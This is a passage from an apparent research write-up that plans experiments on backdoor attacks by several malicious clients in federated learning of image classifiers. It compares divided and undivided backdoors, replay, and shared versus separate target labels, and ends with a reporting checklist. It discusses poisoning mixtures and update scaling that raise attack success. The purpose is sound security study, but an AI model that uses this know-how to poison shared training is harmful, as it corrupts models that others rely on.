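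#### Divided or undivided backdoors

Comparing three clients that each train on all the backdoors with three clients running DMBA would show what distribution itself adds. The two attacks are similar when DMBA uses replay, because every malicious client then trains on all three backdoors. Its own backdoor makes up 57% of its poisoned images, compared with a third in the other attack. Without replay, its own backdoor makes up 100%.

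The three attacks therefore form a scale from complete division of the backdoors (100%) to none (one third). Liu and colleagues tested 100% and 57%, and success was far higher at 57%. If it rose further at one third, that would show that dividing the backdoors lowers success and that replay only partly makes up for the loss. If it was highest at 57%, DMBA's mixture would have an advantage over equal shares.

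The undivided attack seems likely to achieve at least as high an ASR, because each client's training would then correct any damage to the other backdoors. In the Dual Model Replacement experiments, one participant planted three backdoors that all succeeded more than 98% of the time, although the conditions favoured the attacker. Repeating the five attacks with a limit on update size would test whether distribution still helps against defences.

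#### Different labels or a shared one

The last two attacks in the table use the same clients, triggers and rounds, and differ only in their labels. For trigger $i$, the cost of having separate labels is

$$I_i=\mathrm{ASR}_i^{\text{shared}}-\mathrm{ASR}_i^{\text{separate}}.$$

A large value would show that the conflict between labels causes most of the damage. A value near zero, with low success in both attacks, would suggest another cause, such as the scaled updates or weak triggers.

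This difference combines two effects, because triggers with a shared label can also help one another. Another control would separate them. One client plants its backdoor as usual, and the other two send equally scaled updates that they have trained only on clean images. If $\mathrm{ASR}_i^{\text{alone}}$ is the result, then

$$I_i=\left(\mathrm{ASR}_i^{\text{shared}}-\mathrm{ASR}_i^{\text{alone}}\right)+\left(\mathrm{ASR}_i^{\text{alone}}-\mathrm{ASR}_i^{\text{separate}}\right).$$

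The first bracket is the help a trigger gets from other triggers with the same label, and the second is the harm from triggers with different labels. Suppose a trigger succeeds 95% of the time when all the triggers share a label, 80% when it is alone and 5% when the triggers have separate labels. Of the 90-point difference between shared and separate labels, 15 points come from losing the help and 75 from interference.

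#### What the existing tests cover

Liu and colleagues tested one backdoor per client with separate target labels, both with and without replay, which isolates the effect of replay. They also tested overlapping target labels, but that test can't serve as the single-target baseline because they describe the overlap as partial and report no version without replay. With replay, the three backdoors already worked well with separate labels, so there was little interference left for a shared label to remove.

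#### Order and number of runs

Three backdoors can go into the model in six orders. The comparison could use six random seeds, each with a different order, so the same backdoor doesn't always benefit from going in last. For each seed, all five attacks should use the same data and order. If one attack did better than another with all six seeds, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of about 0.03.

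Adding one attack-free run to each set makes 36 runs per dataset, or 108 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. Testing each backdoor alone would add 54, for a total of 162, less than a fifth of the number that Lian and colleagues ran.

### A reporting checklist

Lian and colleagues propose a list of what papers on attacks by several clients should report. Adapted to several targets, the essentials are:

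- The ASR of every backdoor, with the lowest and the highest.
- Clean accuracy beside that of a matching run without an attack. The triggers should be tested on the unattacked model too, because Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers could reach an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning.
- The malicious updates that the server received in each round, their scaling, and the share that any defence accepted.
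- The ASR of all the backdoors in the same later round, counted from the last malicious update by any client, with clean accuracy in that round.
- The results for each random seed, including any runs that failed, with the order in which the backdoors went in.
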